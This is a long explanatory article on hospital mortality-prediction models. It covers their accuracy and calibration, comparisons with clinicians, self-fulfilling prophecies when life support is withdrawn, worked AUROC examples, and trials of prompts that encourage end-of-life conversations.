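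The ability to rank patients by risk seems to carry over to new patients and, in some cases, new hospitals. The Duke researchers trained a model on more than 31,000 adults at one hospital, then tested it there and at two others. According to HealthExec, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.89 in every dataset. When they ran the model on live records for more than 4,500 patients in early 2019, the AUROC was 0.86. The early-warning system at the two hospitals with a 2.3% death rate had an AUROC of 0.884 in its live test.

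A model's percentages may not carry over to another hospital as well as its rankings do. If that hospital saves more patients with the same test results, the model will overestimate its patients' risk while still ranking them correctly. Ruth's family would then hear a percentage that was too high for her hospital.

Even a perfectly calibrated 85% is an average for a group. Suppose 100 patients share Ruth's estimate, and a feature on a brain scan divides them into 50 with a 75% risk and 50 with a 95% risk. A model without that feature would give all of them 85%, while a model with it would give Ruth either 75% or 95%, and both would be well calibrated. Her doctors may know something that puts her in a smaller group, so they have good reason to ask what information the model used.

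### Doctors and models on the same patients

A model that makes many errors could still be more accurate than the doctor's own guess. To find out, researchers need both predictions for the same patients at the same time. *Comparing Clinician Estimates versus a Statistical Tool for Predicting Risk of Death* reports such a comparison from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Between February and June 2022, researchers emailed clinicians on the first afternoon after a patient's admission and asked them to mark on a slider the probability that the patient would die within 45 days.

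The competing model was a logistic regression trained on 14,591 earlier admissions. It used routine blood tests, age, sex, body measurements and recent admissions. It did not use the type or stage of cancer, or how well the patient could manage daily life, all of which a doctor would normally consider.

The analysis covered 911 patients, of whom 229 (25%) died within 45 days. The model had an AUROC of 0.834 and the clinicians 0.753. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.853, so the clinicians evidently had useful information that the model lacked. This is consistent with what happened at NYU Langone, where patients usually did better when physicians disagreed with a high-risk alert.

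The larger difference was in calibration. The model's percentages closely matched the observed death rates, whereas the clinicians consistently overestimated the risk of death. This is surprising because most earlier studies found that oncologists were too optimistic about survival. Acting on the clinicians' overestimates would have done net harm in any decision requiring a risk of death of at least 50%.

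The model did better than the clinicians at every threshold, but it showed no net benefit for decisions that require a risk of about 85% or more, such as withdrawing life support because a patient is very likely to die. The researchers intended the model for a different use. The hospital now shows the estimate in the patient's record and, if the risk is high, emails the attending doctor to arrange a goals-of-care conversation within 48 hours.

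Clinicians who had known a patient for at least a week predicted death better (AUROC 0.804) than those who had known the patient for less time (0.728), but even those who had known the patient longer overestimated the risk. Ruth's intensive care doctors met her four days ago, so they would belong to the group with the lower AUROC.

Clinicians also estimated a higher risk of death for some groups, after the researchers adjusted for the model's prediction and other characteristics. Their estimates were 6 percentage points higher for African American patients and 8 points higher for Asian American patients than for white patients. They were also 7 points higher for patients who did not speak English than for those who did. If these patients were no more likely to die than the model predicted, the clinicians were too pessimistic about them. A model that leaves out race and language avoids that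 error but can still make others, for instance if one group's blood tests are less complete.

The comparison has limits. Clinicians answered only 31% of the surveys, and those who replied may have been more confident or less busy than the rest. They gave first impressions within 24 hours of admission, before seeing how the patient responded to treatment. The researchers excluded 69 admissions because the model could not produce a score from incomplete data, although a doctor would still have had to make a judgement about those patients. The study took place only at the hospital where the model was developed, so it doesn't show how the model would perform elsewhere.

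Press coverage can make comparisons between AI and clinicians sound more decisive than they are. Researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston developed FaceAge, which estimates biological age from a photograph of the face. They trained it on nearly 59,000 pictures of healthy people aged 60 or over and tested it on about 6,200 cancer patients in the United States and the Netherlands. The American Hospital Association's *Can a Selfie Really Estimate One's Age and Predict Cancer Outcomes?* (2025) reports that FaceAge outperformed clinicians at predicting short-term survival.

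PYMNTS's *AI System Can Predict Cancer Survival Prognosis Better Than Doctors, Researchers Say* makes the same claim in its headline, but it quotes a more modest finding from the paper, that clinicians' predictions improved when they could also see the output of a risk model that used FaceAge. This supports giving doctors the estimate as extra information, but it doesn't show that they should defer to it.

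### Estimating risk from a photograph

In December 2026, news outlets reported on a Danish model that estimates a person's risk of death from a photograph of their face. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen used about 28,000 smartphone photographs that hospital staff had taken for routine purposes, such as confirming a patient's identity. They linked the pictures to national death records, trained the model on the older photographs and tested it on the newer ones. According to New Atlas' *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death*, the model's ranking score was 0.80 for deaths within three days and 0.77 for deaths within 30 days.

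Those scores are lower than the AUROCs of several models that use full hospital records, though the patients and periods differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a single picture contained a striking amount of information. Among patients whose vital signs looked reassuring, the odds of death within 30 days were about 13 times as high in the quarter the model ranked at highest risk as in the quarter it ranked at lowest risk.

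Patients with 13 times the odds of dying can still be likely to survive. If 0.5% of the lowest-risk quarter died within a month, 13 times the odds would mean that about 6% of the highest-risk quarter died and about 94% survived. A nurse could reasonably check on those patients more often, but that result could not justify a decision about life support.

Sky News Arabia's *بصورة واحدة للوجه.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يقدر خطر الوفاة* adds that the patients' median age was 73 and that the university claimed a 34% improvement over the hospitals' early-warning score in classifying patients at risk of early death. It does not explain how the researchers calculated the 34%, so readers can't work out how many more deaths were identified or how many false alarms were avoided.

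The early-warning score may also be the wrong comparison, because it combines measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure, while the model uses the patient's appearance. It would be fairer to compare the model with an experienced nurse, who also looks at the patient. New Atlas mentions a 2019 Danish study in which staff's quick impressions predicted short-term deaths better than formal triage categories.

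Staff took the photographs about six days after admission on average, and fewer than one in ten on the first day, although several reports describe the model as a tool for patients arriving at an emergency department. After six days, a patient may look ill because of what has happened in hospital. The model may also have picked up incidental details, such as posture or how the photograph was taken. Its performance dropped most when the researchers covered the eyes, but this doesn't show what information the model was using there.

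The researchers still have to test the model on pictures taken when patients arrive at several hospitals, check whether it works equally well across skin tones and lighting conditions, and find out whether showing clinicians the result improves care. In a patient like Ruth, a ventilator tube and swelling from a head injury could also hide or change the features the model relies on.

### Deaths that come without a rising score

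A model can also give a low estimate to a patient who is about to die, and running it more often does not always prevent this. At the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, a 10% risk threshold identified 67.2% of the patients who died within 180 days. The other third had an estimated risk below 10%.

Parikh and colleagues studied how the estimates changed as death approached. Every Thursday the software had calculated a new risk estimate for each patient with an appointment in the following week. For 3,280 patients who had died, the researchers collected all the estimates from the last six months of life and used a statistical method to group each patient's curve with others of similar shape.

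In 63.9% of the patients, the average predicted risk started fairly high and kept rising until death. In the other 36.1%, it stayed low until about 30 days before death and then rose sharply. For those patients, a doctor who waited for a high score would have had about a month to discuss treatment, and often less, because the software updated the estimate only when the patient had an appointment.

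The late rise may be due to missing information. Patients with this pattern had fewer appointments near the end of life, so the model had fewer blood tests and recorded diagnoses to use. But some patients with frequent appointments followed the same pattern, and their warning signs may not have appeared until late.

The researchers chose these patients because they had died. At the time, a doctor looking at a low, flat line could not have known whether the patient had a month to live or was one of the many who would survive.

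Patients whose risk rose steadily were more likely to enter hospice and less likely to die in hospital or spend time in intensive care during their last month. The scores may not have caused these differences, since doctors may have noticed the same decline themselves. Parikh and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on a score could delay care for patients whose risk rises late. They suggest that these patients may do better if clinicians offer palliative care soon after diagnosing a serious illness, without waiting for an algorithm to prompt it.

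## Can a wrong prediction of death be discovered?

If Ruth's family agree to withdraw life support this afternoon, she will almost certainly die, and the hospital will record a death before discharge. Anyone who later checks the software's accuracy will count her death as support for its 85% estimate of her risk of dying. They would do the same if Ruth had been one of the 15 patients in 100 who would have left hospital alive with continued treatment, because nobody will see what that treatment would have done.

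A prediction that helps to cause the outcome it predicts is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that such a prediction need not be wrong. If Ruth would have died anyway, the prediction changed only how and when she died, but if she would have recovered, it led to her death. The hospital's records look identical in both cases, so researchers can't use even the correct predictions to judge how good the model is.

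Overly optimistic predictions are easy to discover. If doctors continue treatment and the patient remains permanently unconscious, they and the family live with the result, and the doctors may be more pessimistic next time. Nothing similar happens to a doctor who was too pessimistic. Mertens and colleagues worry that this imbalance gradually pushes doctors and researchers towards predicting poor outcomes. They still think withdrawing life support can be highly reasonable, as long as doctors admit that it settles an outcome that was uncertain until then.

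These deaths make up a large part of the data. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Clive, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identified 938 patients in Boston hospital records who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 444 (47%) died after doctors withdrew life support, 189 of them within three days of admission. Brain injuries like Ruth's show the same pattern. In *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, 55 of 169 patients died, 45 of them after withdrawal. A model trained to predict death from such records largely learns when doctors stop treatment.

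### How a 30% chance of survival becomes 0%

Suppose 1,000 unconscious patients, group A, share a feature that the software records, such as a pattern on a brain scan. If doctors treated all of them, 300 (30%) would survive. But the doctors think the outlook is worse, and they withdraw treatment from 700. For simplicity, assume they pick the 700 at random and all 700 die. Of the 300 who stay on treatment, 30% survive, or 90 people. The records therefore show 90 survivors among 1,000 patients, or 9%.

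Suppose developers train a model on a hospital's records, and it predicts a 9% chance of survival for one group of patients. The hospital then adopts a rule that doctors should withdraw treatment when the predicted chance is below 10%. Nobody in the group receives treatment, and survival falls to 0%. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 0%, and every later death in the group will be consistent with that prediction.

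*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same percentages to illustrate the withholding of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or more. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO machines may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would never find out because it no longer offers them ECMO.

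The usual measure of accuracy can improve while this happens. Suppose there is also a group B of 1,000 patients, whose predicted and actual survival rates are both 80%. Doctors treat all of them before and after the rule takes effect.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 90 | 0 |
| Survivors in group B | 800 | 800 |
| Total deaths | 1,110 | 1,200 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.92 |

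To calculate the AUROC, pair every survivor with every patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor was in group B and the other patient in group A. If both were in the same group, they have the same prediction and the pair counts as half. Before the rule:

pairs = 890 × 1,110 = 987,900

correct = 800 × 910 = 728,000

same group = (800 × 200) + (90 × 910) = 241,900

AUROC = (728,000 + 241,900 / 2) / 987,900 ≈ 0.86

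After the rule:

pairs = 800 × 1,200 = 960,000

correct = 800 × 1,000 = 800,000

same group = 800 × 200 = 160,000

AUROC = (800,000 + 160,000 / 2) / 960,000 ≈ 0.92

The 90 survivors in group A had been the evidence against the model, because it gave each of them a lower chance of survival than the 200 patients in group B who died. The rule removed that evidence by ending treatment for those 90 patients. A calibration check would show a discrepancy, because the model predicted 9% survival in group A and no one survived. But a reviewer who didn't know about the rule might conclude that the model was too optimistic.

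### What the mathematics proves

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. Once a hospital uses the model to choose treatment, they call it harmful if a group of patients does worse, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises.

The proof covers a deliberately simple hospital. The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each have only two possible values. Before adopting the model, the hospital treats everybody or nobody. Afterwards, it uses a threshold to treat one group and not the other. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group includes some survivors before and after the change.

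Suppose a hospital uses a model to reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted chance of survival, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance. The model's AUROC then cannot fall once the model is in use. If the hospital used to treat everybody, and the treatment was helping the group that no longer gets it, the model is also harmful. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the old data, so an excellent score in earlier testing doesn't rule out this harm.

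Group A doesn't quite fit these assumptions, because its doctors were already treating some patients and not others. In a version that fits, the hospital first treats everybody, and 300 patients in group A and 800 in group B survive. The hospital then withdraws treatment from group A, and 10 patients in that group survive without it. The AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.91, and 290 more people die.

The AUROC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and began treating only group B, the AUROC would rise because more people in group B survived. To interpret the change, a reviewer needs to know what care patients received before. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, and harm could occur even when the treatment's effect differed little between the groups.

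Their medical example shows why a poor outlook is a bad guide to who should lose treatment. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it keeps the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital has taken radiotherapy away from the patients it helped most. They now die sooner, so the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours even better than before.

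Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays well calibrated after the hospital starts using it for decisions, then in each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The model's prediction for a group stays the same, so if it matches the group's survival rate both before and after, that rate cannot have changed. A model that saves lives through better treatment decisions must therefore lose some calibration.

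The retrained model for group A is perfectly calibrated as long as nobody in that group receives treatment. Its calibration shows that nothing has changed since the retraining, but the harm had already occurred by then.

In real hospitals, unlike the one in the proof, doctors treat some patients and not others for reasons that vary, and risk scores have more than two values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. Their results show that good accuracy after a model's introduction does not prove that the model is safe, but they don't show how often models cause this kind of harm.

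### When success looks like failure

A useful model can also appear to be wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it predicts a 60% risk for each of 100 patients. Staff immediately give them fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 35 develop low blood pressure instead of 60. Anyone comparing the predictions with the outcomes would conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

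The hospital might then switch off a model that was helping. Or it might recalibrate the model to predict 35%, and staff might respond less urgently to the lower figure. The rescue alerts at the RWJBarnabas hospitals could have this problem, since every death the response teams prevent would make a high score look like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff act on a model's warnings, which would help a hospital tell a bad model from a successful response.

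Past treatment can also hide a danger before anyone uses the model. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its developers hoped hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The model put people with asthma in the low-risk group because in the past they had often received intensive hospital care and done well. Sending them home would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

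### Can developers leave the withdrawn cases out?

Ignoring the 700 patients in group A whose treatment stopped gives the right survival rate. Of the 300 who stayed on treatment, 90 survived, or 30%. This works because the doctors chose at random whose treatment to stop, so the 300 were typical of the whole group.

Doctors don't withdraw treatment at random. Suppose that group A is a mixture of 500 stronger patients, who have a 50% chance of surviving with treatment, and 500 sicker ones, who have a 10% chance. The average is still 30%. The doctors can tell them apart and withdraw treatment from 250 of the stronger patients and 450 of the sicker ones. Among the 300 still on treatment, 125 of the 250 stronger patients and 5 of the 50 sicker ones survive.

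Leaving out the withdrawn cases now gives a survival rate of 43% (130 out of 300), which is too high, while counting them all as deaths gives 13% (130 out of 1,000), which is too low. A family who heard 43% might put a relative through weeks of treatment that they would have refused if they had heard 30%.

Van Geloven and colleagues give a real example of how comparing treated and untreated people can mislead. Researchers in New Zealand used the records of more than 400,000 people to build a model that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The tablets probably do not cause the extra risk. Doctors tend to prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not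 include.

Developers often select patients this way anyway. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should start it.

### Looking for missed recoveries

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who died after withdrawal, but researchers have tried to estimate it. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists from several countries reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients at one hospital who had died before anyone could learn whether their brains would recover. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers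 included them because doctors may have held back some treatment from them too.

The specialists met by video in groups of three or four and reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG). Each specialist then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The researchers used 1% as their main cutoff because earlier work had found that people involved in such decisions considered that figure important.

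Every specialist put the chance below 1% in 518 cases (36%) and at 1% or more in 227 (16%). They disagreed in the remaining 686 (48%). In total, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%).

If each of the 913 people had a 1% chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the specialists put the chance at 10% or higher in only 18 cases. On these estimates, most of the patients would have died or stayed unconscious whatever the doctors did, but a minority had a chance that some families would have wanted to take.

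The estimates may be too low, because the specialists knew that the patients had died. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients were also more pessimistic than those from elsewhere, which may reflect local habits. The timing of withdrawals is another reason for caution. A quarter of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke and survived took more than 91 hours to wake.

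For brain injuries like Ruth's, researchers have compared similar patients instead of asking specialists. William Sanders of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues used data from TRACK-TBI, an American research project on traumatic brain injury. The data covered 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). The researchers calculated how likely each patient was to have life support withdrawn, based on factors such as demographics, social circumstances and the injury. They then matched patients who had died after withdrawal with others who had a similar likelihood of withdrawal but stayed on treatment.

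HealthDay's *Survival Possible for Some With TBI for Whom Treatment Was Withdrawn* (2024) reports that outcomes among patients who stayed on treatment suggest a substantial proportion of those who died after withdrawal could have survived and become at least partly independent. Medical Xpress' *New study shows recovery potential in patients with traumatic brain injury* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that a lifetime in a vegetative state or with very severe disability "is not a common outcome", even after a very serious injury.

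Matching, like leaving out the withdrawn cases, can correct only for differences that someone recorded. If doctors withdrew treatment because they saw something at the bedside that worsened a patient's outlook, and nobody recorded it, the matched survivor would make the dead patient's chances look better than they were. The study is good evidence that some patients lost a real chance of recovery, but weaker evidence of how many did.

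Researchers in Pittsburgh have since used the same kind of matching to follow recovery for two years. UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) reports that patients often recover later than early prognostic timelines allow.

### The reply from hospitals that wait

Some doctors answer that careful testing and a longer wait make such mistakes very unlikely. After a cardiac arrest, the Charité hospital in Berlin combines several tests and usually observes the patient for at least seven days before withdrawing life support. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors there sometimes continued treatment despite poor test results. Those patients left hospital in a coma or awake but unresponsive. The team followed them long term and found no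 unexpected late recoveries.

This is the right kind of evidence, because these patients lived long enough to show whether the doctors were wrong. It supports the Berlin protocol, but not a decision made on the second day at a hospital with fewer tests. The patients who stayed on treatment may also have differed from those who didn't. Doerrfuss and colleagues list self-fulfilling prophecy as a major possible problem in their EEG study, since the doctors deciding on treatment knew the EEG results.

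The study also includes a wrong prediction that was discovered only because treatment continued. A 67-year-old woman had almost no electrical activity on her EEG, although she had received no continuous sedation for more than four days. Other studies had found no patient with such a result who recovered well. Yet when she left intensive care, the researchers classed her outcome as favourable, meaning that she was at least conscious. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that EEG, her case would have been counted as a correct prediction of a poor outcome.

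*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a study of patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest, cites a large evaluation of European guidelines in which no patient recovered if two different kinds of test both indicated a poor outcome. This is reassuring only to the extent that those patients stayed on treatment, because doctors who withdraw treatment can't find out whether the patient would have recovered with it. The finding also doesn't cover patients with unclear results, and doctors at the hospital in this study limited treatment early in about a third of those patients.

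### Predicting survival with treatment

Ruth's family need to know how likely she is to survive if treatment continues, but her 85% is based on past patients, some of whom stayed on life support and some of whom did not. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state which treatment decision a model is for and then predict the outcome under each option. They call this prediction under intervention.

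One way of doing it is to give extra weight to treated patients who resemble those whose treatment stopped. In the mixed version of group A, doctors continued treatment for 50 of the 500 sicker patients, so each of those 50 stands in for 10 people. They continued it for 250 of the 500 stronger patients, so each of those stands in for 2. The 5 sicker survivors then count as 50 and the 125 stronger survivors as 250:

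estimated survival = (5 × 10 + 125 × 2) / 1,000 = 30%

This gives the right answer only because the records show which patients were sicker. If the doctors had judged who was sicker from something they saw and never wrote down, developers could not calculate the weights. And if doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 500 sicker patients, even perfect records would contain no outcomes for sicker patients who stayed on treatment.

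In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) doubt that these conditions usually hold in coma care, because doctors withdraw treatment based on the same judgement that the model is supposed to support.

Mertens and colleagues suggest collecting data in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, so that researchers can see more outcomes. They note that care there may differ in other ways, including less intensive treatment for patients whom doctors expect to do badly. A patient might die because of this, and the death would again appear to confirm the doctors' prediction.

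A simpler idea is to keep the withdrawn cases in the data but count each of them as less than a full death. In the original group A, if each one counts as a fraction w:

estimated survival = 90 / (300 + 700w)

A weight of 1 gives an estimated survival rate of 9%, a weight of one half gives 14%, and only a weight of 0 gives the true 30%. In the mixed version, where 130 of the treated patients survived, a weight of 0 gives 43%, and it takes a weight of about 0.19 to get 30%. Reducing the weight makes the estimate less pessimistic, but developers could find the right weight only if they already knew the true survival rate.

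### Using experts' estimates

Shen and colleagues tried to fill the gap with specialists' opinions. They used data on 2,497 patients who had been unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. The outcome was known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital and 342 did not recover. The other 1,429 had died after withdrawal, organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so nobody knew whether they could have recovered. For each of these 1,429 patients, the researchers had three to five of the estimates that Elmer and colleagues had collected.

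The researchers trained neural networks to predict recovery. They adjusted the networks by pulling the predictions for patients with unknown outcomes towards the specialists' average, and by giving more weight to patients known to have had a poor outcome. For patients with known outcomes, they measured the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for recovery, 0 for none), so lower is better.

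| How the network was trained | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate adjustment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong adjustment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The closer a network's estimates came to the specialists', the less accurate they were for patients with known outcomes. The AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only that measure would think the three networks were equally good. About 68% of these patients recovered, so a program that gave every patient a 68% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.22. Both adjusted networks scored worse than that. They had moved closer to the specialists largely by lowering everyone's estimated chance of recovery, including that of patients who later recovered.

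The network trained only on known outcomes was probably too hopeful about the other patients. It had basic information such as age, heart rhythm and early responses to pain, while the specialists had also seen brain scans and EEGs. But the specialists may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and training a model on their opinions could reintroduce the self-fulfilling prophecy. Shen and colleagues caution that agreement with the specialists is not the same as accuracy, and they don't name a best model.

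The method is also expensive. Elmer and colleagues needed 1,032 hours of specialists' time to review one hospital's patients.

### Hiding the score, or randomising it

A hospital can test a new model without showing its predictions to the doctors. This stops the model from influencing the results of its own test, but older tests can still influence them. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a nerve test used after cardiac arrest, with an estimated false positive rate of 7.7%. If that test wrongly indicates a poor outcome and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, a new model that makes the same mistake will appear to be right. Many studies also lack basic blinding. In a review they cite, only 9 of 73 studies of such tests reported that the treating doctors did not know the results.

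Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials, like the one that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use or not use an algorithm applied to nurses' notes. By comparing all the patients in each set of units, such a trial can show whether patients like Ruth do better or worse where doctors can see mortality estimates, without anyone having to know whether her 85% was right.

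These trials are slow and costly, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model or the hospital's care may have changed by the time the results arrive. Researchers would also need to record, months or years later, whether survivors woke up and what they could do.

A trial in group A would still detect the harm done by the 10% rule, because 90 of 1,000 patients would survive in hospitals without the model and none would survive in hospitals with it. But 300 could have survived if everyone had received treatment. The other 210 would die in both sets of hospitals, so the trial would not reveal them. To find those patients, doctors would have to keep treating people they expect to die or never wake up. Mertens and colleagues consider that hard to justify when the prediction is credible and the patient may suffer as a result.

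## Does seeing a score change what clinicians do?

A doctor who sees Ruth's score of 85% might arrange a talk with Ruth's family that she would otherwise have put off. The doctor might also change Ruth's treatment, such as by deciding against dialysis if Ruth's kidneys failed. If the score is far too high, the doctor might still trust it over her own more accurate judgment.

Researchers know most about how seeing a score affects conversations, mainly from projects on ordinary wards and in cancer clinics. They have less evidence about treatment. Experiments on whether doctors follow wrong advice mostly involve diagnosis or simulated patients. Trials of any kind are scarce. Of the 121 palliative care studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed, only 7 tested an intervention.

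### Two early tests

In 1993, Murray and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that doctors treating severe head injuries changed their use of certain treatments when they received computer predictions of their patients' outcomes. They used these treatments more often for patients with a good predicted outcome and less often for those with a poor one. This is early evidence that a prediction can change care, but it doesn't show that the change was for the better.

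Two years later, a much larger American trial, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), found almost no effect. Connors, Dawson and colleagues reported the results in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. When patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, only 47% of their physicians knew it, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death.

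The researchers then randomly assigned another 4,804 patients and their physicians, by specialty group, to an intervention or to usual care. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on every day up to six months, the outcome of resuscitation, and the patient's level of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse met the patient, family and staff several times to find out what the patient wanted and encourage them to talk.

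In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders more often or earlier. The time patients spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death was 0.97 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07), so a reduction of more than about 13% is unlikely. Pain did not improve and hospital costs did not fall.

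The results may differ because SUPPORT reported averages. If doctors gave 20% more treatment to patients with good predictions and 20% less to an equal number with poor ones, the average would stay the same even though every patient's care had changed. Murray and colleagues could see such a shift because they looked at the two groups separately. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, however, because SUPPORT counted days in intensive care before death. Many of the patients it counted probably had poor predictions, so their treatment should have fallen.

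The two studies also involved different decisions. A neurosurgeon can decide alone whether to order a treatment, but writing a do-not-resuscitate order earlier requires a conversation that many doctors avoid. The estimates in SUPPORT may also have been less decisive. Its patients had nine diagnoses and 47% of them died within six months, so many predictions were probably near the middle of the range, which gave doctors little reason to treat more or less.

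Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, collected eleven explanations that critics had offered for the trial's failure and examined ten of them. Critics said that doctors had ignored the nurses too easily, or that the intervention had been too polite, had presented the information badly or had begun too late. Lynn and colleagues judged each of the ten inadequate. Several of the team had worked on SUPPORT, so they knew the trial well but also had a stake in defending how they had run it. The eleventh explanation, which they left to a companion paper, was that better decisions about individual patients are the wrong way to improve dying in hospital. If that is right, a more accurate score would not have changed the trial's result, because hospital routines would still have determined most of the care.

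### Asking for one conversation

More recent projects require less of doctors. They flag a patient and prompt the doctor to have a conversation or call the palliative care team, rather than supplying a set of probabilities in the hope that care improves.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in nine cancer clinics in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020). All the clinics began with usual care, then adopted email and text prompts in random order over 16 weeks, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The prompts were meant to encourage serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about what patients understand of their illness and what matters most to them. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many of these conversations they had recently held and how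 that compared with their colleagues. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week whose predicted risk of death within 180 days was at least 10%. Clinicians also got a text reminder on the morning of the appointment unless they had opted out.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that after 40 weeks, clinicians who received machine learning–triggered prompts recorded a serious illness conversation at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.4% under usual care. After adjustment for clinic and period, the odds of a conversation were 2.6 times as high. Every clinic had adopted the prompts by week 17, so the later months had no comparison group.

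It is hard to say how much of this came from the model. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments with patients the model had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about mortality risk, but the emails may also be responsible, since they counted conversations with any patient.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial at the same cancer centre, with 4,450 high-risk patients whose clinicians all received the text reminders. Within six months, 11.2% of patients had a recorded conversation when nothing was added to the reminders. The figure was 11.5% when clinicians also received comparisons with colleagues, 11.5% when patients instead received a short questionnaire to prepare for the talk, and 14.1% with both. The comparisons alone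 added almost nothing to the reminders. But neither trial tested reminders about patients chosen without a model, such as everyone with advanced cancer, and those might have worked just as well.

The Mayo Clinic's tool predicts which hospital patients need palliative care, rather than which will die. Wilson, Ramar and colleagues tested it in 12 nursing units at two hospitals between August 2019 and November 2020 (*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, 2023). The rate of palliative care consultations was 44% higher with the tool than with usual care (95% confidence interval, 11% to 92%). The researchers analysed only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomised patients, and losing a third of patients can upset the balance between groups that randomisation is meant to create.

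The other projects had no randomised comparison. *Quality Improvement Study Using a Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction Model* (Walter, Ma and colleagues) compared 197 stays at Duke University Hospital before alerts began with 282 afterwards. All the patients had a raised predicted risk of death. A staff member checked the model's list, then paged and emailed the doctor. The adjusted share of patients with a recorded planning conversation rose from 6.0% to 56.5%.

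That is by far the largest increase in any of these studies, and several things besides the score could have contributed. Doctors received a new template for recording conversations, so they may have started documenting ones they were already having. After the alerts started, the researchers excluded patients who were about to go home, which removed some of those least likely to have a conversation. The pandemic also began partway through the study.

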